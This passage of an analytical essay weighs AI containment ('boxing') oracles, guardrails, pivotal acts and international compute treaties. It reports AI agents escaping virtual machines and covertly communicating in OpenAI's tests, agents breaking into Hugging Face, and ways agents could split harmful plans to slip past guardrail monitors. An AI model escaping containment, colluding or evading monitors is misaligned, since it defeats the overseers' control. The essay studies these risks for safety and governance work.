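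He is more hopeful about a decade in which people first build aligned AI researchers of roughly human ability. He thinks a billion of them, working at a hundred times human speed, could plausibly solve the rest of the alignment problem in a few years. But developers would have to trust those AIs before relying on their research, so they would need to solve part of the problem first. Because of this and other delays, the AI Futures Project proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if governments adopt the plan, and he and his co-authors give only a 5–20% chance that anything like it happens.

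These are one forecaster's judgements, and he acknowledges that views differ widely. But only someone far more optimistic than he is would think the leads in the table are long enough.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much time each would allow. A strong international agreement might allow around ten years, and determined support from the US government one to three. A careful company acting alone would have only the months by which it led its competitors. Such a company has a reason to save those months until its AI systems can do much of the safety research, because it would then get more done in each month. But those systems would also be the most able to defeat the box.

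### A simple model of the wait

A few lines of arithmetic show how the risks inside and outside the box add up. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a given kind of disaster happens. Let *b* be the hazard rate of the boxed system, covering both escapes and harmful answers. Suppose there are also *k* outside developers with unboxed systems, each with hazard rate *h*. If all the rates are constant and the disasters are independent, the chance of getting through *T* years without any disaster is

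exp(−(*b* + *kh*)*T*).

The exponential comes from dividing the period into many short steps. The chance of getting through each step safely is slightly less than 1, and multiplying these chances together gives a smooth decline.

Nobody knows the real values, so these are only illustrative. Suppose the boxed system has a hazard of 1% a year and six outside developers have hazards of 2% each, for a total of 13% a year. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 77% over two years, 50% over about five years and four months, and 27% over ten years.

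If the box were perfect, so that *b* was zero, the chances would rise only to 79% and 30%, because 12 of the 13 percentage points of yearly hazard come from outside. The box still helps. If the same system had no good box and *b* was 20% a year, the chance of getting through two years would be only 53%. But once the box is fairly good, improving it further adds very little.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

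| Assumption | No disaster in 2 years | No disaster in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 77% | 27% |
| Perfect box | 79% | 30% |
| Outside systems catch up only after 4 months | 80% | 28% |
| Outside hazard halves after year two | 77% | 44% |
| Two more outside developers every year | 74% | 5% |
| The six outside developers always fail together | 94% | 74% |
| *h* is equally likely to be 0% or 4% | 79% | 49% |

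A four-month lead hardly changes the result. Only the boxed system poses a risk during those months, but the outside hazard applies for the remaining 20. If the lead lasted the full two years, the chance of getting through them safely would be 98%. A lead therefore helps a great deal if it lasts as long as the owner needs to wait, and very little otherwise.

Halving the outside hazard after two years raises the chance of getting through ten years safely by 17 percentage points, compared with 3 for perfecting the box, but the chance is still below one half. For a 90% chance, the total hazard could be only about 1.05% a year, and the box alone would account for nearly all of that. A ten-year wait is reasonably safe only if the outside hazard almost disappears and the box is also very good.

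Constant rates are unrealistic. The outside hazard could rise as models improve and more developers join, or because close competition leads teams to take fewer precautions, as in the race model. It could also fall as defences improve. If the number of outside developers grew by two a year, the chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 5%, even if each new developer were no more dangerous than the first six.

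Independence is doubtful too, because developers tend to make the same mistakes. If the six outside developers' disasters always happened on the same occasion, the six would count as one, and the ten-year chance would rise to 74%. If the other values are right, the real figure should be between 27% and 74%. One disaster could also trigger another, for example if an escaped AI released a second AI, but this doesn't affect the result because the model stops at the first disaster.

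The last row of the table matters because nobody knows *h*. Suppose it is equally likely to be zero, because outside systems are harmless, or 4%. The average is still 2%, but the ten-year chance of avoiding disaster is 49% instead of 27%. In the dangerous case a disaster will probably come early, and in the harmless case the later years add no outside risk. Two quiet years would raise the probability of the harmless case only from 50% to 62%, while ten would raise it to 92%. A year or two without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that outside systems are harmless.

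### Should the owner upgrade the boxed system?

The model treats *b* as constant, which is roughly reasonable only if the system in the box stays the same. Each upgrade puts a more capable system behind barriers designed for an earlier one, and those barriers may no longer be adequate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in 2023 could do hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Over roughly the same period, their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%.

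An upgrade also makes much of the developer's safety evidence obsolete, because training can change a system's goals as well as its abilities. A thousand safe days with the old version are weak evidence that the new one is safe, so the developer has to start the audits again.

Suppose, for illustration, that the box's hazard starts at 1% and doubles with each yearly upgrade. In the fifth year it would reach 16%, more than the combined 12% from the six outside developers. The box would have a 73% chance of holding for all five years, compared with 95% for a system that never changed.

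If the owner freezes the system instead, *b* might fall, because staff can repair each weakness they find while the system gets no better at finding new ones. But the barriers still need upkeep, and staff who have seen nothing go wrong for years may grow careless.

While a boxed AI stays frozen, systems outside the box keep improving. OpenAI released GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, on 7 August 2025. By 20 April 2026, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a slightly higher score on Epoch's index. If OpenAI had boxed GPT-5 and never improved it, the model would have stopped being exceptional within nine months. Its answers would have become less useful each month, especially to anyone defending against newer systems.

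This suggests another way the need for a box could end, probably the most likely one. A developer can stop worrying much about releasing a frozen system once outsiders have systems that are just as dangerous. The box would have held long enough, but people would be safe only if they had used the time to prepare.

The loss to society from freezing may be smaller than the loss to the developer. Kokotajlo expects that even AI that stayed at its 2026 level would transform the world over 20 years on the scale of the internet, because people have barely begun to use what already exists. If every developer froze at once, people would still get most of that benefit. If only one developer freezes, it bears the loss alone, and the risk from AI systems outside the box hardly changes.

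An owner could also upgrade the system in steps, pausing at each level until the barriers and audits had caught up. With a lead of a few months, the owner could perhaps pause only once before a rival overtook it.

### What developers say about the wait

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but hasn't said what those improvements would look like. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the condition has been met. OpenAI may be able to wait a long time, because it says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. Its models use stored copies of web pages instead.

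OpenAI also had AI agents look for weaknesses in the new arrangement. They found ways out of the virtual machines meant to hold them, and a way to communicate with one another. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and now watches for models that try to cooperate. The result suggests that *b* was well above zero even though the box's builders already knew about the July attack.

In The News International's paraphrase of an interview, Altman says that sandboxes work only for a limited time, and that as models become more capable, people may find no trace of how the models got out. He thinks that monitoring extends that time, but that real safety requires models that have taken on human values, and that research on how to achieve this is at an early stage.

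If the paraphrase is fair, Altman is waiting for alignment, which is the hardest condition to confirm and probably the slowest to reach. OpenAI's published condition is looser, since better monitoring or stronger barriers might meet it while alignment remained unsolved. OpenAI could make the condition checkable by naming a test in advance and stating how much access it would restore after a pass. For example, the test could require that independent teams using the strongest available models fail to break out for a year.

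## Can a boxed oracle protect the world from other AIs?

A developer with the only powerful oracle might be able to use its answers to make everyone safer before rivals caught up. In January 2018, Sotala and another commenter disagreed about whether oracle researchers had always had this goal. They were commenting on *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a forum post advising people worried about an AI catastrophe to look for technical rather than political solutions.

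Sotala used oracles to show what that advice misses. Even an AI that wants to stay in its box is useless, he wrote, if other people have reasons to let theirs out. The other commenter replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution to oracle research already knew this, and recognised that the world would end if several organisations had oracles for a significant time. The commenter said these researchers were instead working on whether someone who had the only oracle for six months could save the world rather than end it.

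The six-month figure is the commenter's, not Sotala's, and nobody in the exchange argued that six months would be enough. Sotala answered that he couldn't find this aim in four papers on confinement from 2010 to 2016, which discussed only whether containment was feasible. The commenter thought researchers kept quiet about it because it would sound like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe", and admitted that this was hard to check. Sotala accepted that the commenter was in a position to know. The papers support Sotala's complaint, but the only evidence for the researchers' private aims is the commenter's word.

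A six-month lead is about as long as the longest that anyone has recently measured. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* considers Karnofsky's scenario in which an imaginary developer, Magma, has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. Yudkowsky has argued that a few cooperating projects could not stop someone else from building a lethal AI three months or two years later, and that even several major governments couldn't if they were unwilling to start nuclear wars over it. The owner of the only oracle would therefore need to ask for something that changed the situation, and have a way to tell whether the answer was safe to use.

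### An oracle that only proves theorems

Yudkowsky wrote an imagined conversation in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to go wrong. Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. She hides the hardware from the AI behind three layers of simulation, then limits its answers to a few bits. When Bob asks what anyone could do with so few, Alice suggests asking the oracle which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that a misaligned oracle could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI, so people couldn't trust even a one-word answer.

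In Alice's last design, the AI writes proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof and reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the checker. Nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this design might work, but says it is now useless.

Alice proposes asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis can be proved, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but says his own field, the mathematics of AI alignment, would have gained perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking of the right theorems. An oracle that also suggested what to prove would be far more useful, but it would also have many ways to influence how people design future AIs. Bob fears it would slip in some trick that let it take over.

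People can safely accept an answer if they settled beforehand what would count as correct, but the answers to questions that precise usually change little. Bob also sets a high standard. He dismisses general progress in mathematics as adding one more thing to a big pool, but a use of AI can do a lot of good without meeting his standard.

Events in 2026 came close to Alice's proposal. Mills reported that Claude helped present a proof of the hypothesis Alice asks about. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model alongside its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many included proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

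None of these results protected anyone from the agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer, as Bob would have predicted. But nobody had chosen the theorems for their bearing on AI risk, so this doesn't rule out finding useful ones. The results also show that an AI can write long formal proofs, which was the most speculative part of Alice's design.

The difference between a formal proof and an ordinary manuscript matters a lot if the author might be misaligned. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, fills a few hundred printed pages. The formal version has about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A mathematician who could read a thousand steps an hour would need 250 years of full-time work to read 500 million. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because a small program checks every step. But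 somebody must confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means, and anyone who reads an AI's manuscript for its ideas reopens the channel that Alice closed.

### Which theorems would help?

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a thought experiment in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. A fairly shallow AI that was good at mathematics and little else would then be a plausible way to save the world. In reality there is no such offer, so people would still have to find a theorem whose proof was nearly as valuable.

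*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that a boxed AI could safely solve mathematically specified problems through interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger, untrusted machine. In a standard example, the checker needs to find out whether two large networks of points and lines are really different or are the same network drawn twice. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles the names of its points, and asks the machine which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful machine can always tell. If they are the same, the machine can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

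This kind of proof is unusually well suited to use with a misaligned oracle. If the networks differ, each question has exactly one correct reply, so the oracle can't hide a message in its choice of wording and still pass. It could fail on purpose, but that would give people very little information.

Someone still has to state a useful question mathematically before a proof oracle can help. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* suggests several uses, but a critic replied that only one seemed plausible. That one would require a formal definition of what it means for an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest. The author guessed that a boxed superintelligent theorem prover would bring most of the list within reach. The critic's objection seems stronger, because a better prover doesn't supply the definitions.

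*Provably safe systems* (2023) is much more ambitious. It proposes that people require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and check the proof on cheap, reliable hardware. The check would work whether or not the AI was aligned. The proposal assumes that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for such proofs, which is realistic for some software. But a proof about a new drug would depend on a mathematical model of the human body, and nobody has one accurate enough. A valid proof about a faulty model could make a dangerous drug look certain to be safe.

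A proof-only oracle would probably be most useful for verifying software. Sarma and Hay explain that engineers already use theorem provers to verify mission-critical programs, but that constructing these proofs is often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics. An oracle could do much of that work. For example, engineers might write a program that handles messages from the internet, along with a precise statement that no message can make the program write outside its own memory. If the checker accepts the oracle's proof of that statement, no attacker, whether a person or a far more capable AI, can exploit that kind of flaw.

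People should write the program themselves in that case, or specify its behaviour very fully. A program written by the oracle could satisfy the statement about memory and still do something harmful that the statement didn't mention. Even if the program were fully verified, attackers could get in through stolen passwords, faulty chips or bribed employees, and organisations would need years to replace the software they already run. This work would help defend against other AIs, but it would be hard to finish in six months.

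### Finding and repairing flaws

Developers can also use a strong model to find flaws in existing software without proving anything. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave defenders restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. This resembles the commenter's plan to use a temporary lead, although Mythos Preview works as an agent and Anthropic was not its only user.

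If a model claims that a program has a flaw, testers can easily check by running the proposed attack against a copy of the program on an isolated computer. A repair is harder to check, because tests can show that the attack now fails and the program still does its job, but not that the new code has no hidden weakness. If the model might be misaligned, people could use it to find flaws but write the repairs themselves.

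Checking and repairing the flaws could easily use up the lead. If an oracle reports 3,000 serious flaws and the software's maintainers can confirm and repair 20 a day, they would need 150 days, or about five of their six months, before anyone began installing the last repairs. In the meantime, the list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Attackers can also use each published repair to work out where to look, as the Firefox attacks showed.

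Repairing only some of a system's flaws still helps, though less than one might expect from the number of repairs. If a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Repairing 90 of the flaws reduces that chance to about 40%. The number of repaired flaws is therefore a poor measure of success, and it would be better to have fresh attackers try to break in before and after the repairs.

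### Help with alignment research

An oracle could protect the world much more widely by helping people work out how to build aligned AIs, because other developers could also use the method. AI systems already do a good deal of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

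Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which cover research in general, including work that makes models more capable. The ratings are evidence that AI can do much of the research, but not that its alignment research is sound. Claude also does this work as an agent that can run its own experiments. People would have to run experiments for a boxed oracle, which would be slower but would let them see each experiment before it happened.

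How much people must trust the oracle depends on what they ask for. A method for detecting misaligned models is fairly easy to test. Researchers could train some models to have hidden aims, keep the details from the oracle, and check whether its method distinguishes those models from ordinary ones. If the method works, it doesn't matter much why the oracle proposed it. But the test provides little evidence about how the method would work on far more capable models, and a misaligned oracle could propose a method that catches crude cases and misses systems like itself.

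A theory of how to design a safe superintelligence is much harder to check, and Bob feared that it could hide a trick. People can't test the theory by building the system first, because a failed attempt might be a disaster. They could have several differently trained models criticise the theory, which would help to the extent that those models didn't share its author's aims. So an oracle can help most safely with the parts of alignment research that have measurable results, which may not be the most important parts.

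### Using a predictor to check what agents do

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose keeping AI agents but using something like an oracle to block their dangerous actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls this system Scientist AI. One part of it produces theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty, and the system is meant to have no goals in the world.

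Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified kind of harm. If the estimate is above a limit that people have set, software blocks the action. The guardrail considers many theories, because the most likely one might be wrong. If *Tᵢ* is a theory, *D* the data and *a* the proposed action, then

P(harm | *a*, *D*) = Σ P(*Tᵢ* | *D*) · P(harm | *a*, *Tᵢ*).

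Suppose one theory has a 95% chance of being true and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, while another has a 5% chance and puts the risk at 40%. The overall estimate is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, but it would allow the action if it used only the more likely theory. A very cautious guardrail could use the highest risk that any plausible theory gives, here 40%, but it would also block many harmless actions.

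An agent with a guardrail is faster than an ordinary oracle because nobody has to read and approve each step, so a company could keep most of the benefits of an agent. The guardrail can also act as an alarm. If it misses 1% of harmful actions and the agent tries 300 of them, at least one will probably get through (the chance is about 95% if the misses are independent). But if the company stops the agent the first time the guardrail blocks a harmful action, one can get through only if the guardrail misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance.

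Real agents could make this harder by dividing a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent, so the guardrail would have to predict their combined effect. To do that, it might need to understand the world about as well as the agent does. If Gwern is right about learning, a purely passive predictor would fall behind. The predictor might also learn unwanted aims by accident. The safety proof by Bengio and colleagues assumes that this won't happen, but nobody has established that for the kind of network developers would use.

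Even an excellent guardrail works only on agents whose owners install it. Criminals running an open-weight model would leave it off. Scientist AI could make careful companies' agents much safer and reduce the pressure on those companies to choose between safety and speed, but it can't by itself stop a careless or hostile developer.

### Stopping the other projects

A commenter in the 2018 discussion argued that a technical solution works for only one AI, so a developer who ignores politics could protect the world only by using the first AI to take over the world by force. On this view, the first AI would have to be a military one.

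Yudkowsky and others use the term "pivotal act" for a use of AI that durably removes the danger from other AI projects. The usual example is destroying or disabling the computers that rivals need. A less destructive one is scanning the brains of 50 safety researchers and running the copies at a thousand times normal speed. In six months, each copy would experience 500 years, and together they would do 25,000 years of work. An oracle could supply only the designs. People would have to decide to trust a plan no human could have devised, then build the technology before rival projects caught up.

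*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, argues that planning to shut down all rival projects by force does harm long before anyone has the means to do it. An organisation with this plan has to recruit people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will struggle to cooperate with it, and its members will find it harder to trust each other as it grows.

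Rivals and governments would also have good reason to race the organisation, steal its model or attack it first. In the race model, this amounts to greater enmity, which raises the chance of disaster. A secret plan would avoid this only while every employee kept quiet.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* includes a defence of pivotal acts. The defence assumes that advanced AI destroys the world by default, that various deliberate actions could prevent this, and that no smooth process will lead to a good future without them. On those assumptions, general warnings against heroism or sudden change are weak, because they could be right about nearly every situation in history and still not help people recognise an exception.

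Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a disaster is if nobody attempts a pivotal act. Let that probability be *d*, and suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 30% chance of ending the danger, a 10% chance of starting a catastrophic war, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of disaster is then 0.1 + 0.6*d*. If *d* is 90%, the attempt reduces the chance of disaster to 64%. If *d* is 10%, the attempt raises it to 16%. At 25%, the attempt makes no difference. This calculation leaves out Critch's main point, that an organisation can cause some of the harm merely by planning a pivotal act.

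In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that many institutions acting within normal politics could together achieve what others expect from one decisive act. His example is a kind of immune system against dangerous AI. Yudkowsky doubted that this example is politically acceptable. If it isn't, Critch would still need to show that such a process exists. But the same uncertainty applies to pivotal acts, since nobody has a workable plan for one that would cause only acceptable damage.

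An oracle's owner could also take partial measures, such as repairing software, advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the dangers to other developers. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* defends a collection of similar measures, while recognising that many people think the odds are too poor for anything less than a complete plan. Most partial measures still help if the pessimists turn out to be wrong.

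### Who would control the only oracle?

If one organisation had the only very capable oracle, that organisation could still be dangerous even if the oracle itself were safe. It could ask for military plans, investment advice or ways to win over the public, and get better answers than anyone else could. An oracle good enough to help its owner stop every rival AI project could probably also help its owner dominate governments.

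*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how people might avoid this. Its author hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI will understand the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and promise to share the benefits. They would use their AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Later they would hand control to an AI with good values of its own, before a sociopath could seize power and create a permanent dystopia. The plan depends on whoever happens to be first having good character and keeping control of an AI that many others would want to take.

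The computer engineer Wei Dai worries that an AI might give even well-meaning owners so much power so quickly that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. He also worries that, while trying to help, it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. When Dai rated plans like this as highly dependent on human judgement, another researcher disagreed, because he imagined competent, careful people who would use the AI once to shut down unsafe projects. A third participant replied that choosing such people makes failure less likely but doesn't make the plan less dependent on their judgement. That seems right, and nobody could test in advance how those people would behave with so much power.

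Owners could limit their own power by building an oracle that answers fewer kinds of questions. An oracle that only proves statements about software gives its owner little control over other people, especially if the owner publishes the results. Requiring several separate institutions to approve each question would also help. But these restrictions also make the oracle less able to stop a hostile rival, so a harmless oracle can't give its owner a decisive advantage.

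### Which plans need a lead?

In 2019, Dai compared five "success stories", ways that AI safety research might lead to a good future. An oracle could play the main part in three of them, as a pivotal tool, an interim improver or a research assistant.

| Plan | What the AI does | Lead needed | Needs strong global coordination | Can accept a less capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | Takes over the world and runs it according to human values | High | No | Yes |
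| Pivotal tool | Performs a limited decisive act, then waits for instructions | High | No | Yes |
| Corrigible contender | Follows its users' wishes and competes with other AIs | None | No | No |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Cures diseases and solves other problems while people work on safety | None | Yes | Yes |
| Research assistant | Speeds up research and so extends its developer's lead | Low | No | Some |

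The corrigible contender is the only option that needs neither a lead over other developers nor global coordination, but it has to be as capable as its rivals. It therefore can't tolerate the delays and lost abilities that a strict box usually brings. A developer who wants to keep an oracle boxed has to rely on a lead, other developers' restraint, or both.

The research assistant plan looks easiest to start, because it needs only a small lead. But Dai describes it as a step towards one of the other plans, so the developer would still have to choose what to do with the time gained. A rival with a similar assistant could speed up just as much, which would leave the lead unchanged.

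The interim improver suits a boxed oracle best, since a cure is still valuable if it arrives a few months late. Dai credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was less sure that it required strong coordination. Shah thought a safe system of this kind might be as competitive as an unsafe one, so people wouldn't need to coordinate so closely. But he agreed that they would need to if powerful misaligned AI turned out to be very easy to build.

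## Could all developers be held to containment?

A developer with neither a long lead nor the most capable system can realistically keep its oracle boxed only if its rivals hold back too. If a rule bound every developer, no team could win the race by taking fewer precautions, and one developer's misjudgement would no longer be enough to release a dangerous system. But inspectors would need to be able to verify compliance, and governments would have to accept the rule.

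### What the rule would have to cover

The rule would have to define which systems developers must box. A definition by ability, such as "can find unknown flaws in secure software without help", fits the danger well, but developers can't apply it until they have built the system and tested it. A definition by the amount of computing used in training can be applied before the system is built, but it goes out of date as training methods improve.

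The rule would also need to specify how secure the box must be. Requiring only a network barrier would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's test had one. A stricter rule could require that outside teams try to break out and fail, but inspectors would have to repeat that exercise whenever the software changed.

A containment requirement would also have to set how long a system must stay in the box. If every developer copied OpenAI's policy of isolating a model only until it passes a safety review, they would all box their training runs but continue to sell agents.

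Even a well-written rule would be hard to enforce, because an unboxed system can run on only a few chips. For example, a model with one terabyte of weights would fit on 13 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, which are much easier to find. A developer could also disconnect a system for an inspector's visit and reconnect it the next day. The most detailed proposals therefore limit training, which would stop developers from building dangerous systems at all.

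### A halt instead of a box

The best-developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) divides it into two parts. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop AI development on demand. A "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until researchers have good reason to think they can continue without risking catastrophe. Governments could build the switch before deciding whether to use it, so people who disagree about the danger could still support building it.

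Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train anything.

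The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

The halt could end once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's conditions for going back online, but someone would still have to judge whether the researchers were right.

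A halt would prevent anyone from training a stronger boxed oracle, however good the box, while allowing existing models to keep working as agents with no box at all. This makes sense if the main danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. It is less reassuring about models that people can already download, which a treaty can't recall. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and say governments must stop before anyone trains a system that is dangerous merely to run. Otherwise, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would be more invasive. By October 2026, an open-weight model could already turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, so it may be partly too late, at least for hacking.

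Every country able to build such systems would need to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues also accept that the treaty would have large downsides. People would lose the benefits of better AI, inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments might misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than the treaty would. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is 50 years away would expect decades of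 surveillance with little benefit.

Another objection is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to trust.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could check whether developers comply with a limit on training because frontier AI depends on specialised, expensive chips from a small number of manufacturers. Under the draft treaty, they would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how owners use them. Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

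Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the buildings to tell whether the chips inside were training a new model or running an old one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this monitoring. To monitor research, Scher and colleagues propose interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

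If each chip manages 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, the 16 chips in the allowance can perform 8 × 10^15. They would need about four years for a run of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not get far above the limit. A run of 10^22, which is large enough to need approval, would take only two weeks. The allowance therefore protects well against secret frontier training but much less well against smaller runs.

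Inspectors could miss several other things:

- Someone might run a stolen or previously trained model on an unmonitored cluster, which is the case that matters most for containment.
- A government might have hidden a large stock of chips before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but expect them to become more likely.
- A new method might need far fewer chips, or a different kind of hardware.
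- Researchers might exchange ideas in conversation, which leaves no trace in a data centre.

Export controls show how hard it is to keep track of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export controls are an imperfect comparison for a treaty, because China wants the chips and has no reason to help enforce the controls. Under a treaty it would have agreed to the limits, though it might still cheat.

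### How quickly a limit goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take

*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. At *g* = 3, it needs 1/27 of the computing after three years. At *g* = 6, it needs 1/216.

| Yearly improvement | Computing needed after 3 years | Time until a 10^24 capability needs only 10^22 |
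|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30% | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7% (1/27) | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 0.5% (1/216) | 2.6 years |

The last column shows how long it would be before anyone could legally and secretly train a model as capable as one from the largest training run the treaty allows today. The hidden cluster of 16 chips would take four years to reach that capability now, but after three years of progress it would take 54 days at the middle rate and about a week at the fastest.

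All of these rates are uncertain. The factor of 3 is a historical average that Scher and colleagues take from earlier research, and they warn that progress sometimes comes in jumps. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The factor of 6 illustrates what would happen if AI systems sped up research by about 60%. A ban on research might slow progress to a factor of 1.5 or less, especially since researchers would lose the huge clusters they use to test new ideas. This is why the treaty's research ban matters so much, although it is also the part that inspectors would find hardest to check.

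Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency with the power to do this. But as the limit fell, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. After three years at the middle rate, the allowance of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. A limit on computing can therefore give protection for several years, perhaps a decade if research slows a lot, but not indefinitely.

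### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect countries to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival with a very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, or lose control of the AI and put everyone in danger. Countries would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and knowing this, none would start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

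Threatening to attack rivals' AI projects needs much less cooperation than a treaty, but it would not encourage anyone to box an AI. A perfectly contained oracle could still design weapons for its owner, so a rival would have almost as much reason to attack it as to attack an agent. The owner also couldn't easily prove that the oracle was contained.

Good security would also undermine deterrence. Barnett and Scher point out that projects would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals, yet open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. On RAND's scale of security levels, developers would have to stay at about SL3, but an AI worth boxing needs SL5. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

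Mistakes would be much more dangerous under mutual sabotage than under a treaty. Suppose one large data centre in 50 hosts a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies identify 90% of these but wrongly suspect 5% of the others. Only about 27% of the suspected sites would actually host a forbidden project. Bombing the wrong building may start a war, whereas inspecting it would only waste a day. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war under mutual sabotage as high and the danger of losing control of AI as medium. They rate the danger of losing control as low under a halt. These ratings are judgements, and both writers favour a halt.

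### A shared pace

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises it. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work in each company with access similar to an employee's. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

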